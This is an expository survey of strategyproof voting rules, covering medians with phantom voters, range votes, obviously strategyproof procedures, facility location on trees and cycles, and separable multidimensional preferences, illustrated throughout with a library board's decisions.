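The phantom p_k is the outcome when k voters report 1 and the rest report 0, and proportionality requires this to equal k/n. For three voters the phantoms are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and 0 and 1 cancel in the median. Anonymity need not be assumed, because proportionality also fixes a_S for every coalition S at a value that depends only on the size of S. Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Wortman Vaughan had reached the same rule in work on dividing a budget, assuming anonymity and continuity. Jennings and colleagues show that neither assumption is necessary.

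The uniform-phantom rule also selects the outcome the library board reached when it took the average and its members kept adjusting their reports. That outcome was 50 hours on a scale up to 168 and 40 hours on a scale up to 100. On the first scale, the uniform phantoms are at 56 and 112, and the median of 30, 40, 50, 56 and 112 is 50. On the second, they are at 33⅓ and 66⅔, and the median is 40.

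The equilibrium outcome under averaging matches the uniform-phantom median because both satisfy the same condition. In an equilibrium with outcome y, everyone who wants more than y reports the top of the scale and everyone who wants less reports the bottom. On the scale from 0 to 1, y must then lie between the share of voters with peaks above y and the share with peaks at or above y, which is the condition that defines the uniform-phantom median. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, recall the general principle that one can replace a rule that people manipulate with a rule that performs the manipulation for them. Applying it to averaging gives the uniform-phantom rule, and the board members no longer need to guess one another's reports.

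A weakness of uniform phantoms is that the outcome depends on where the scale ends. In the same example, lowering the top of the scale from 168 to 100 hours lowers the outcome from 50 to 40, although nobody's wishes change. The plain median is 40 on both scales. Anyone who adopts uniform phantoms therefore has to justify the ends of the scale as well as the rule.

### How a designer chooses phantoms

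The simplest choice puts every phantom at one end or the other. With n − k phantoms at the left end and k − 1 at the right, the rule picks the kth-lowest report. If a board of seven wants long library hours only when at least five members favour them, it can place four phantoms at 0 and two at 168, which selects the third-lowest report.

Jennings and colleagues show that, on a scale without gaps, these quantile rules are the only anonymous strategyproof rules that do not depend on the units, apart from rules that ignore the votes. Here, not depending on the units means that stretching the scale for every report stretches the outcome in the same way. This property matters when the numbers on a scale are only labels, as on a scale from political left to right. The third-lowest report always has a clear meaning on such a scale, but a phantom placed a third of the way along it would not.

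Phantoms can also protect the status quo. Suppose the number of voters n is odd, c phantoms are at the present value, and the others are split equally between the two ends. The outcome then leaves the present value only if at least (n + 1 + c)/2 voters want to move in the same direction. On a board of nine with four phantoms at the current 40 hours, a change requires seven members. With all eight phantoms at 40, every member must want a change in the same direction, and the hours then change only by the smallest amount any member wants.

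A designer who has beliefs about the voters can use them to decide where to place the phantoms. Gershkov and colleagues start with two alternatives, a status quo and a reform. If m of the n − 1 phantoms are placed at the reform, it wins whenever at least n − m real voters support it. The best m depends on how much supporters and opponents typically have at stake.

In the previous section's example, 49 of the 100 residents would each gain ten units from 60 hours and 51 would each lose one. Suppose the planner knows these typical stakes in advance, but not who holds which view. With t supporters, the longer hours raise total welfare when 10t is greater than 100 − t, that is, when t is at least 10. The planner therefore places 90 of the 99 phantoms on 60 hours. The 49 supporters then win, and total welfare rises by 439 units without anyone having to state how strongly they feel. But ten people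 could now overrule ninety, even if the planner had misjudged the stakes.

With more alternatives, the planner considers one pair of neighbours at a time. Moving a phantom from one alternative to the next matters only when it shifts the median, so the planner compares the two alternatives only in those cases. If the voters' private numbers are independent and uniformly distributed, Gershkov and colleagues find that each alternative should receive phantoms in proportion to the share of voters expected to rank it first. With 101 voters, an alternative that 30 percent are expected to rank first should receive 30 of the 100 phantoms. In large populations, the result is close to the best that a planner who knew everyone's preferences could achieve.

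A planner who follows this advice gives prior beliefs almost as many votes as the electorate has. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the phantoms move the outcome in the wrong direction, though never outside the range of the real peaks.

Caragiannis and colleagues ask what to do without such beliefs. They estimate a population's average from the reports of people who each want the estimate close to their own value, such as building occupants reporting their ideal temperatures. They judge a rule by its worst-case squared error when values lie between 0 and 1 and there are very many reports.

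- The median has a worst-case error of 1/4. If slightly more than half of the people are at 0 and the rest at 1, the average is almost 1/2 and the median is 0.
- The best strategyproof rules, which include the uniform-phantom median, have a worst-case error of 1/16. If half of the people are at 1/2 and half at 1, the uniform-phantom median is 1/2 and the average is 3/4, and no case is worse than this one.

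This favours uniform phantoms when the group wants something close to the average, for instance because each member's loss grows with the square of the distance. Jennings and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about expected welfare with squared distances and a uniform prior. If losses grow in proportion to distance, the median minimizes the total loss, and this argument for uniform phantoms no longer applies.

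A single phantom also removes the incentive to exaggerate on the board of four, whose peaks were 30, 40, 50 and 64. Omar and Ingrid had that incentive because the rule chose the midpoint of the two middle reports, 45. If the board instead fixes a phantom at 45 before the vote, the median of the five numbers is also 45, and it stays there when Omar reports 30 instead of 40. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that for any symmetric distribution of peaks and an even number of voters, the median with one phantom added anywhere on the line estimates the average at least as accurately as the left or right median.

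### Votes for a range

Some groups have to choose a range instead of a point, such as the opening and closing times of a library. Majority voting on each point separately can fail to produce a single range. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, gives the example of three judgments that run from 1 to 6, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5. A majority accepts the points between 2 and 3 and those between 4 and 5, but rejects those between 3 and 4.

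Miller is mainly concerned with law, where courts must decide which conduct or speech a community tolerates. He also mentions the acceptable range of a language model's answers as another use. His endpoint rules form a range from the pth-lowest lower end to the qth-highest upper end. With p = q = 2, the three judgments above combine to the range from 2 to 5. If p + q is at most n + 1, the result is always a proper range, because it contains at least one voter's own range.

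Strategyproofness again requires a restriction on preferences. One range lies between two others if its start lies between their starts and its end between their ends. A voter with single-peaked preferences whose favourite range is A prefers B to C whenever B lies between A and C. In an example from Yu (2026), *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, someone whose ideal meeting runs from 10:00 to 17:00 must prefer a meeting from 12:00 to 18:00 over one from 14:00 to 20:00.

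Miller proves that under any anonymous strategyproof rule, the lower end of the outcome depends only on the lower ends of the votes, and the upper end only on the upper ends. Each end is then a median with phantom voters. Yu also covers rules that treat voters unequally, provided they use only the voters' favourite ranges. These rules have the min–max form, with a fixed range for each coalition in place of a fixed point.

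The theory resembles that of single numbers until we require efficiency. Yu proves that for an odd number of voters, the only anonymous, strategyproof and efficient rule takes the plain median of the starts and the plain median of the ends, and that for an even number, no such rule exists.

Voters may all gain by trading a change at one end for a change at the other. Suppose the rule takes the earliest start and the latest end, Ruth wants the library open from 9 to 12, and Omar and Ingrid both want 14 to 18. The outcome is 9 to 18. If Ruth cares mostly about the closing time and the other two mostly about the opening time, all three prefer 10 to 17.

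The median rule blocks such trades. Moving the start away from the median start takes it further from a majority of the voters, and the same is true of moving the end away from the median end. Any two majorities share a member, who would be worse off on both the start and the end. With four voters this argument fails. The number of voters sure to resist a move in one direction and the number sure to resist the opposite move add up to only five, so one of these groups can be as small as two, and a group of two for the start need not overlap with a group of two for the end.

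Coalitions can manipulate some of these rules, whereas on a line every strategyproof rule is also group-strategyproof. Suppose Ruth wants 9 to 17, Ingrid 10 to 18 and Omar 11 to 19. The median is 10 to 18, an hour off at each end for both Ruth and Omar. If both report 9 to 19, the outcome becomes 9 to 19. Ruth gets her ideal start and Omar his ideal end, and both gain if Ruth cares more about the start and Omar more about the end. Yu shows that the only group-strategyproof rules of this kind either fix one end of the range in advance or respond to a single voter.

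### Procedures that make honesty obvious

A voter may not realize that a strategyproof rule never rewards dishonesty. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness. It requires a step-by-step procedure in which, at every step, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible result of departing from honesty. A voter then does not need to reason about what the others might do.

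Majority voting among three people fails this test even with two alternatives. A first voter who wants the reform may honestly vote yes and see it fail because both others vote no, or dishonestly vote no and see it pass because both others vote yes. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty is not obviously best, although it is never worse than lying for any given pair of votes by the others.

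The lowest-peak rule passes this test. Suppose a clerk counts up from 0 hours, asking at each number whether anyone wants to stop, and the count ends at the first yes. Someone whose peak is above the current number gets that number if she stops now. If she waits until the count reaches her peak, she gets the current number at worst and possibly something closer to her peak. For the highest-peak rule, the clerk counts down from the top instead.

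The same idea extends to rules that put all n − 1 phantoms on one point, such as the present 40 hours. The clerk first asks each member whether they want more, fewer or the same. If everyone wants more, the clerk counts up from 40 until someone objects, and that number becomes the hours. If everyone wants fewer, the clerk counts down in the same way. Otherwise the hours stay at 40. A member who wants more does no worse than 40 by saying so, and a false answer cannot get her anything better.

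Among anonymous and efficient rules for three or more voters on a finite scale, only those with all phantoms at the same point are obviously strategyproof. If all peaks lie on two neighbouring alternatives, the rule acts as a yes/no vote with a quota. By the argument about majority voting, it is not obviously strategyproof when the quota lies strictly between one and n, so the quota must be n or one at every point below the right end of the scale. The quota can only fall from left to right, so it drops from n to one in a single step, and all the phantoms are at the point where it drops. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme characterized the obviously strategyproof rules on this domain in 2020, including those that treat voters unequally.

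This excludes uniform phantoms and, for three or more voters, the median. The remaining rules give every member a lot of power. If all phantoms are at 40 hours, one member who is content with the present 40 hours can keep them, however many colleagues disagree.

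## Trees, networks and cycles

All the rules so far choose a point on a line. If Ruth, Omar and Ingrid are choosing a site for a new library, the alternatives are points on a road network with forks. Medians still work on such a network if it has no cycle, which is a route that returns to its start without using any road twice. On a network with a cycle, a strategyproof rule that can produce every point must choose one particular voter's peak whenever that peak lies on the cycle.

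### Single-peaked preferences on a tree

A tree is a connected network without cycles, so exactly one path joins any two points. A preference is single-peaked on a tree if the voter prefers *x* to another point *y* whenever *x* lies on the path from her peak to *y*. The definition does not restrict how she compares two points when neither is on the path from her peak to the other. For example, someone who hates hills may prefer a site three kilometres away on flat ground to one a kilometre uphill in another direction.

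A line is a tree without junctions. The simplest tree with a junction is a star, which has a centre joined to at least three leaves. A star with three leaves has four alternatives. A voter whose peak is a leaf must rank the centre second and can order the other two leaves either way, which gives six rankings across the three leaves. A voter whose peak is the centre can order the leaves in any of six ways. The star therefore allows 12 of the 24 possible rankings, while a line of four alternatives allows 8.

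### The tree median

*Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) describes a simple way to find the median of a tree. The search starts at any point. If a branch leading away from the current point holds more than half of the peaks, the search moves into that branch, and it stops when no branch does.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ingrid each want the library at a different leaf of the star. If we start at Ruth's leaf, the only branch leading away holds two of the three peaks, so we move to the centre. There each branch holds one peak, so we stop. The centre is nobody's peak, which cannot happen on a line with an odd number of voters and no phantoms. It is still efficient, because moving the library towards any leaf takes it further from two of the three voters.

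On a larger tree, suppose the roads from villages A and B meet at junction J. A road runs from J to junction K, where a side road leads to village C, and continues to junction M, where it splits towards villages D and E. Of seven voters, one wants the library in A, one in B, two in C, two in D and one in E.

- Starting at A, six peaks lie ahead, so we move to J. Five lie towards K, so we move there.
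- At K, two peaks lie back towards J, two lie in C and three lie beyond M. No branch holds more than half, so the library goes to K.
- Starting at D, five peaks lie ahead, so we move to M. Four lie towards K, so we again end at K.

With an odd number of voters, the procedure stops at the same point wherever it starts. If it could stop at two different points, the branch from each towards the other would hold fewer than half of the peaks. This is impossible because those two branches together cover the whole tree.

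With an even number of voters, the starting point can affect the outcome. If two voters live at each end of a road, no point on the road has more than half of the peaks on one side, so the procedure stops at its starting point. The board has to fix that point in advance, which amounts to placing a phantom vote there.

### Why misreporting fails on a tree

Let M be the median when Ruth reports honestly, and suppose her peak lies in a branch leading away from M. If she reports another point in the same branch, every branch holds as many reports as before, so the outcome stays at M. If she reports a point outside her branch, only a different branch can gain a report, so the outcome either stays at M or moves into that branch. The path from her peak to any point there passes through M, so she likes that point less than M. In the valley, a voter from C who reports D would move the library from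 K to M, which is further from C.

Vannucci notes that majority voting on trees also resists manipulation by coalitions, for the same reason as on a line. With an odd number of voters, a coalition can move the outcome from the median into a branch only if a member whose peak lies outside that branch reports falsely, and that member prefers the median.

Filimonov and Meir (2021), in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees*, give a test for strategyproofness on a continuous tree, where the library can stand anywhere along a road. A rule that can choose every point is strategyproof exactly when any change in one voter's report either leaves the outcome where it is or moves it along part of the path between the old and new reports, toward the new one. This condition extends uncompromisingness from lines to trees.

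The tree median also minimizes the total distance to the voters' peaks, by the same counting argument as on a line. That objective suits a library, but for a fire station, Alon and colleagues suggest, the board might care more about the person who lives furthest away. Even on a line, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a maximum distance less than twice the smallest possible one, and a dictatorship already guarantees at most twice.

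### A majority winner without a majority ranking

Demange (1982) showed that a majority winner always exists when preferences are single-peaked on a tree. With an odd number of voters, the winner is the tree median. Any other site lies in a branch off the median that contains fewer than half of the peaks, and every voter whose peak is outside that branch prefers the median.

Majority voting may still fail to rank the remaining sites. Suppose all three board members want the library at the centre of the star, but they rank the leaves *a, b, d*; *b, d, a*; and *d, a, b*. The centre beats every leaf unanimously, but the leaves form a majority cycle. Demange was looking for domains where a winner always exists even though the majority relation can contain a cycle.

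### All strategyproof rules on a tree

Danilov characterized the strategyproof rules on trees in 1994. He assumed that the rule is tops-only and that voters can have any single-peaked preferences. Every such rule can be built by repeatedly taking medians, starting from dictatorial rules and constant rules, which always choose one fixed point.

Schummer and Vohra (2002), in *Strategy-proof Location on a Network*, explicitly described the strategyproof rules that can produce every point. They assumed that each voter wants the library as near as possible, but showed that the same rules remain strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences.

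1. When all the peaks lie on one path, the rule is a generalized median rule on that path, with a fixed point for each coalition.
2. The rules for different paths must agree where the paths overlap. Suppose the board uses the plain median on the path between leaves *x* and *y*, but the peak nearest *x* on the path between *x* and a third leaf, *z*. If one member wants a site halfway from *x* to the junction and the other two want the junction, the same ballots give two different answers.
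3. When the peaks do not lie on one path, the rules for single paths determine the outcome. For any path between two leaves, replace each peak by the nearest point on that path and apply the path's rule. Exactly one point on the tree is the outcome for every such path that contains it.

The star with a peak at each leaf illustrates the third part. On the path between Ruth's leaf and Omar's, Ingrid's peak counts as a vote for the centre, so the median is the centre. The median is also the centre on the other two paths.

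On a tree, unlike on a line, some anonymous strategyproof rules cannot be reproduced by adding phantoms and taking the median. For example, suppose five voters choose among four villages and the market town in the middle. A village wins if it gets its quota of votes, which is four for one village and three for each of the others. Otherwise the town wins. This rule is anonymous, and it is strategyproof because a voter who lies can only withdraw support from her favourite village or add support to one that she likes less than the town.

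No median with phantoms gives these quotas. With an even number k of phantoms, a village needs 3 + k/2 votes, real or phantom, to win. For three villages to need only three real votes each, each must have k/2 phantoms. Together they would have 3k/2 phantoms, which is more than k unless k is zero, and without phantoms all four quotas are three. Danilov's medians of medians avoid this limitation.

If the library can stand only at a limited number of sites, whether a rule is strategyproof can depend on whether voters care only about distance. Dokow, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design on Discrete Lines and Cycles*, give an example with two voters and three sites in a row, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The rule chooses 2 if either voter reports 2, 1 if both report 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ruth's peak is 1 and Omar reports 0. The outcome is 0, and she can change it to 2 by reporting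 2. If only distance matters to her, 0 and 2 are equally good and she gains nothing, but if she prefers 2 to 0, she gains by lying. Filimonov and Meir characterize the larger class of rules that distance-based preferences allow on discrete trees.

### A profitable lie on a circle

Times of day form a circle. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ingrid must set the time of the library's daily computer backup, and each wants it as close as possible to a favourite time, counting in whichever direction is shorter. Alon and colleagues point out that someone who prefers 23:59 finds 23:57 and 00:01 equally good.

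The tree procedure does not work here because both directions lead from any point to all the others, so there are no separate branches to count. But the board can still choose the time with the smallest total distance to the three peaks, which is always the peak opposite the longest gap between neighbouring peaks.

Suppose Ruth wants 12:00, Omar 22:00 and Ingrid 07:00. The total distance is 15 hours at Ruth's time, 19 at Omar's and 14 at Ingrid's, so the backup runs at 07:00, five hours from Ruth's favourite. If Ruth reports 14:00 instead, the totals are 15 at her reported time, 17 at Omar's and 16 at Ingrid's, so the backup runs at 14:00, two hours from her favourite.

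Ruth gained by moving her report away from the outcome. On a tree, this move would not change the outcome, because her report would stay in the same branch. On the circle, moving away from Ingrid's time also brought Ruth's report closer to Omar's, which made her reported time a better compromise.

### Why one voter controls the circle

Schummer and Vohra prove that on a single cycle, every strategyproof rule that can select any point is dictatorial. Preferences here depend only on distance, so there are far fewer of them than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes.

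1. *A short arc works like a line.* When all reports lie within three hours of one another, the rule has to be a generalized median rule on that arc, with a fixed point for each coalition.
2. *A coalition that has any pull in one place wins everywhere.* Suppose the members of S report 03:00, the others report 02:00, and the outcome is 02:30. If the others move back to 01:00, they do not cross the outcome, so it stays at 02:30. If the members of S then move to 02:00, the outcome becomes 02:00, so S gets exactly what it reports. Repeating the argument an hour earlier each time leads round the clock to the original arc, where S should have got 03:00 instead of 02:30. So the outcome on a short arc is never strictly between the two groups' reports, and each coalition wins either everywhere or nowhere when it pulls clockwise.
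3. *The outcome is always someone's peak.* Each voter can replace her report with a point very close to the outcome, on her own side of it, without changing the result. If the outcome were nobody's peak, this would produce a short arc with an outcome that nobody reported, which step 2 rules out.
4. *One voter beats the other two together.* Put Ruth at 00:00, Omar at 08:00 and Ingrid at 16:00, and suppose the outcome is Ruth's peak. If her peak were 22:00 instead, the outcome would have to be 22:00. Otherwise it would be at least six hours away, and she could get within two hours by reporting 00:00. In the same way, the outcome follows her to 20:00 and then to 19:00. Now let Omar report 17:00. The outcome must stay at 19:00, because 16:00 and 17:00 are both closer to his true peak and he would gain by lying. So Ruth beats both of the others on a short arc, and by step 2 she does so everywhere.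 The mirror-image argument covers the other direction.
5. *Ruth always gets her peak.* If the outcome were ever a different point, the others could report that point and Ruth a point just beside it, and the outcome would not change. But step 4 shows that Ruth wins such a contest.

An induction that treats two voters as one extends the result to larger groups. Step 2 of the argument fails on a line because a line has ends. A phantom voter can make a coalition strong on one stretch of a line and weak on another, but a coalition that is strong on one stretch of a circle is strong everywhere on it.

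The board can avoid the theorem if it knows that everyone's favourite time falls within the same stretch of at most twelve hours. It can then limit reports and outcomes to that stretch, where preferences are single-peaked on a line, and choose the median report.

### Ring roads with side roads

For networks with both cycles and dead ends, Schummer and Vohra consider the smallest connected part that contains every cycle, including any roads that link the cycles. One voter, the cycle dictator, gets their peak whenever it lies in this part. If the dictator's peak lies on a tree attached to this part, the outcome lies between that peak and the point where the tree joins. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (2026) restates the rule for the second case as replacing every peak outside the tree with the joining point, then applying a strategyproof rule for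 that tree.

Suppose a town has a ring road with one side road, and Ruth is the cycle dictator. In Schummer and Vohra's example, the rule chooses the peak nearest the ring when all the peaks are on the side road, and otherwise the point on the ring nearest Ruth's peak. If Ruth, Omar and Ingrid want sites on the side road 8, 3 and 5 kilometres from the ring, the library is built at Omar's site. If Omar wants a site on the ring instead, the library is built at the junction. If Ruth wants a site on the ring, she gets it. The others therefore have a say only when Ruth's favourite site is on the side road.

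### Cycles with few points

The theorem assumes that the outcome can be any point on the circle. Dokow and colleagues study cycles with a limited number of equally spaced points and find that small cycles allow much fairer rules.

With seven points or fewer, three voters can safely use the rule that Ruth manipulated on the clock, which chooses the peak opposite the longest gap. For example, they could use it to pick a day of the week. When this rule does not choose Ruth's own peak, it chooses the nearer of the other two, so she can gain only if it chooses her false report. That report must be at least one step from her peak and closer to it than the current outcome, so the outcome must be at least two steps away. For the false report to win, the gap between the other two peaks must be at least three steps, and the longest gap is at least as large. The three gaps therefore total at least 2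 + 3 + 3 = 8 steps, which requires at least eight points.

This rule fails on longer cycles, but others may work. With two voters, anonymous strategyproof rules that can produce every point exist on cycles of up to 12 points. With three voters, they exist for up to 14 points and for 16, but not for 15. Dokow and colleagues found some of these rules by computer search, and suggest that the exception at 16 is related to whether the number of points is even or odd.

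On any cycle of at least 22 points, the same voter's peak is always within one step of the outcome, however many voters there are. If the board sets the backup to the nearest hour, the cycle has 24 points, so the same member always gets a time within an hour of their favourite. The others can still have some influence. For example, the board could divide the day into twelve pairs of neighbouring hours, let Ruth's report select the pair, and let the others choose between its two hours by majority vote. Ruth is then never more than an hour from her peak, and she cannot get closer by lying.

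Adding a road can also make it possible to avoid a near-dictator. Two voters on a cycle of 14 points cannot avoid one, but a shortcut between opposite points splits the cycle into two cycles of eight. Dokow and colleagues then choose a fixed end of the shortcut if the voters are on different cycles. If both voters are on the same cycle, they use a rule for eight points with a phantom vote at that end.

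### Drawing a ballot at random

A dictator's choice can make the voters' total distance from the chosen point n − 1 times the smallest possible total. This happens when the other n − 1 voters all want the opposite point. Drawing one ballot at random does much better. If the two points are one unit apart, the majority's point wins with probability (n − 1)/n and gives a total distance of one unit, while the other point wins with probability 1/n and gives a total of n − 1 units. The expected total is 2 − 2/n units. Alon and colleagues show that under this rule the ratio of the expected total to the smallest possible total never exceeds 2 − 2/n on any network, and that on a circle no coalition can lie so that all its members gain.

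For three voters the approximation guarantee is 4/3. Reshef Meir improved it to 7/6 on a circle in 2019, according to *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle* (2025). His result assumes that voters care only about distance. *Unanimous and strategy-proof probabilistic rules for single-peaked preference profiles on graphs* allows many more preferences. On a cycle, these include any that become single-peaked once the cycle is cut at some point, which can differ between voters. In that setting, if the network has no dead ends, the only unanimous strategyproof rules are those that draw a ballot with fixed probabilities and adopt its first choice.

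## Several dimensions with separable preferences

So far the library board has settled one question at a time. Suppose it must now set both the weekly opening hours and the yearly book budget. An alternative is then a pair of numbers, such as 40 hours and $20,000, and the alternatives fill a rectangle instead of a line. With more questions, they fill a box with one dimension per question.

The simplest extension of the median rule to several dimensions applies it to each one separately. The outcome is the coordinatewise median, the point whose coordinate on each dimension is the median report on that dimension. Whether a voter can gain by misreporting then depends on whether their preferences on one dimension change with the outcome on another.

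### Separable preferences and city blocks

A preference is separable if the best value on each dimension does not depend on the values on the others. Ruth's preference is separable if she wants to open for 30 hours whether the book budget is $10,000 or $50,000. It is not separable if she wants to open for fewer hours when there are fewer books to lend.

Taking medians also requires that voters like a value less the further it is from their best one. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (1993), combined the two requirements in one definition, which Peleg and Sudhölter restate. The distance between two alternatives is the sum of their differences on all dimensions. A point *y* lies between *x* and *z* if going from *x* to *z* through *y* is no longer than going directly. On a line, this is the ordinary meaning of "between". In a plane, the points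 between *x* and *z* fill the rectangle that has *x* and *z* at opposite corners. A preference with peak *p* is multidimensional single-peaked if the voter prefers *y* to *z* whenever *y* lies between *p* and *z*.

Suppose Ruth's peak is (30, 20), meaning 30 hours and $20,000. She must then prefer (40, 25) to (50, 30), because (40, 25) lies in the rectangle between her peak and (50, 30). She may rank (40, 25) and (32, 40) either way, because the first is better on books and the second is better on hours.

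*Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, working paper 1981, journal article 1983) uses a stricter definition of separability, in which a voter's ranking of any two values on one dimension never depends on the other dimensions. Under the looser definition, Ruth may prefer 35 hours to 25 when the library has few books and 25 to 35 when it has many, as long as 30 is best in both cases. The looser definition is enough to ensure that no voter can gain by lying.

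### Why honesty is safe on each question

Suppose Omar reports (40, 30) and Ingrid reports (50, 10). As in the vote on hours alone, Ruth can then get any number of hours from 40 to 50. She can also get any budget from $10,000 to $30,000, so her option set is a rectangle.

Her peak, (30, 20), lies outside the rectangle. The nearest point in the rectangle on both dimensions is (40, 20). It lies between her peak and every other point in the rectangle, so she prefers it to all of them. If she reports honestly, the outcome is (40, 20), because 40 is the median of 30, 40 and 50, and 20 is the median of 10, 20 and 30.

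The argument works for any number of voters and dimensions. It also works if the board uses a different generalized median rule on each dimension, because every such rule leaves each voter an interval to choose from. Ruth's best vote on the hours does not depend on how the vote on books will go.

### Yes/no questions

If a question has only two answers, every preference over them is single-peaked, so only separability matters. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, studied groups that choose a subset from a list of objects. For example, the board might choose which of three projects to fund: a café, an evening course and a children's corner. A member's preference is separable if adding a project to any set improves the set exactly when she likes the project on its own.

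Under voting by committees, each project has its own list of winning coalitions, and the board funds a project if its supporters form one of them. Generalized median rules likewise give each point on the axis its own list. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou proved that, when voters may hold any separable preference, voting by committees rules are the only strategyproof rules under which every set of projects can win.

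With three voters, there are 18 possible lists of winning coalitions for one project, so there are 18³ = 5,832 rules for three projects. If the rule must be anonymous, the board can choose only how many votes each project needs, which leaves 27 rules. For example, it could require one vote for the children's corner, two for the evening course, and all three for the expensive café.

Separability fails when projects are substitutes or complements. If Ruth wants either a café or a vending machine but not both, her best vote on the café depends on whether the vending machine passes. Separate ballots do not let her express this.

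### Why a strategyproof rule must separate the questions

Border and Jordan proved that, for alternatives in a space of any number of dimensions and voters who may hold any separable preference with a peak, a strategyproof and unanimous rule must decide each dimension separately. The outcome on each dimension depends only on the voters' peaks on that dimension, and the rule for that dimension is also strategyproof and unanimous, so Moulin's results about a line apply to it. No strategyproof and unanimous rule can therefore let a board member who cares little about books give up influence over them in return for more say over the hours.

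Border and Jordan first show that such a rule uses only the voters' peaks. Given that, the rule must decide each question separately because voters may have lopsided tastes. Border and Jordan's proof also relies heavily on such voters.

1. Suppose that Ruth's report on books can change the hours. With her hours peak at 30 and everyone else's report fixed, one report on books leads to 40 hours and another leads to 45.
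2. The rule sees only peaks, so it treats Ruth like anyone else with the same peaks. One such person cares so much about the hours that books hardly matter to her. If her true peak on books is the one that leads to 45 hours, she gains by reporting the other.
3. If the two results lie on opposite sides of her peak, say 25 and 35 hours, some people with these peaks prefer 25 and others prefer 35. Whichever result an honest report brings, some of them have a reason to lie.
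4. So no voter's report on books can change the hours. If all the voters change their reports on books, one after another, the hours stay where they are.

The rule for a single dimension can give voters unequal weight. Border and Jordan describe how the oil companies of the Iranian Consortium set Iran's total annual output under a procedure adopted in 1954. Each company's vote counted in proportion to its fixed share, and the chosen output was the highest level that companies holding at least 70 percent of the shares had voted to reach or exceed. If the companies had voted on several quantities this way, they would have needed a separate count for each.

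Barberà and colleagues proved that, for multidimensional single-peaked preferences, every strategyproof rule that can produce every alternative is a generalized median rule on each dimension.

The separation holds even without single-peaked preferences. Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, proved that if voters have separable preferences without ties, and the domain includes a rich enough variety of them, every strategyproof rule decides each component separately. Suppose the board appoints a chair and a treasurer, and members may rank the candidates for each office in any order. If three or more candidates can win each office, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that each office has a dictator. The dictators can be different people, so Ruth could appoint the chair and Omar the treasurer.

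Le Breton and Sen also show that the domain of all tops-separable preferences, meaning those with a fixed best value on each component, cannot be enlarged without making every strategyproof rule dictatorial. A particular rule may still be strategyproof on a somewhat different domain. For a given generalized median rule on continuous dimensions, Berga (2002) identified a maximal domain on which the rule is strategyproof, and the preferences in that domain again satisfy a variation on single-peakedness.

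### Outcomes that everyone would like to change

Because the rule decides each question separately, its outcome cannot depend on which questions matter most to a voter. A unanimous strategyproof rule is always efficient on a line, but it can be inefficient when there are several dimensions.

Suppose the library has three branches, and each can get a new reading room of any size from 0 to 1. Ruth wants a full-sized room at the first branch and nothing elsewhere, so her peak is (1, 0, 0). Omar's peak is (0, 1, 0) and Ingrid's is (0, 0, 1). At every branch two of the three members report 0, so the coordinatewise median is (0, 0, 0) and the board builds nothing. Suppose each member prefers outcomes closer to their peak in Euclidean distance. The point (0, 0, 0) is at distance 1 from each peak, while (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is at distance √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.82. All three members would therefore rather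 build a room of size 1/3 at every branch.

Peleg and Sudhölter give an example with yes/no questions in which majority voting is inefficient. In a version with the three projects, Ruth values the café at 4, the evening course at −1 and the children's corner at −2. Omar values the course at 4, the café at −1 and the corner at −2. Ingrid values the corner at 4, the café at −1 and the course at −2. A majority rejects each project, so everyone gets 0, but funding all three would give everyone 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. Ju (2001) confirms in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Voting Rules for Separable Weak Orderings* that only dictatorial committees are efficient with three or more objects.

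The members could agree to vote for everything. No single member would gain by breaking the agreement, because each project would still have two votes. But if Ruth and Omar both voted honestly while Ingrid kept to the agreement, the café and the course would pass and the corner would fail. Ruth and Omar would get 3 each, and Ingrid would get −3.

Peleg and Sudhölter proved that all generalized median rules in several dimensions have this feature, which game theorists call coalition-proofness. If a group can agree on false reports that make all its members better off, some smaller group within it gains by breaking the agreement, and the smaller group's own plan is stable in the same sense. On a line the protection is stronger, because no group can make all its members better off by agreeing on false reports. In several dimensions, the instability of these agreements protects the board from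 secret pacts, but it also stops the members from reaching an outcome they would all prefer, unless they can bind one another to the deal.

With two dimensions and an odd number of voters, the coordinatewise median is always efficient, for the same reason as the plain medians of opening and closing times. A majority opposes any move on each dimension, and any two majorities share a voter, so every change makes someone worse off. With three dimensions, the three majorities may have no voter in common. At the three branches, Omar and Ingrid oppose a room at the first, Ruth and Ingrid at the second, and Ruth and Omar at the third, so no one opposes all three rooms.

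The efficiency result for two dimensions can fail when the number of voters is even. In Border and Jordan's example, two voters each decide one dimension, so the outcome is a corner of the rectangle between their peaks, while the efficient points form an arc from one peak to the other. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) point out in *Voting on multiple issues* that phantom voters can also make the result fail, because they can move the outcome outside the area enclosed by the real voters' peaks.

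### Who names the dimensions

Two members may disagree only about how to word the ballot, and the wording can decide the result. Suppose the board sets spending on print books and e-books, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and members again care only about Euclidean distance from their peaks. Ruth's peak is (0.5, 0.5), Omar's is (0, 1) and Ingrid's is (1, 1).

- If the board votes on the two amounts, the medians are 0.5 and 1. The outcome, (0.5, 1), is 0.5 away from every member's peak.
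- If the board votes on total spending and on the difference between print and e-books, the reported totals are 1, 1 and 2, and the differences are 0, −1 and 0. The medians are 1 and 0, which means 0.5 for each kind of book. Ruth gets her peak, and the other two are 0.71 away from theirs.

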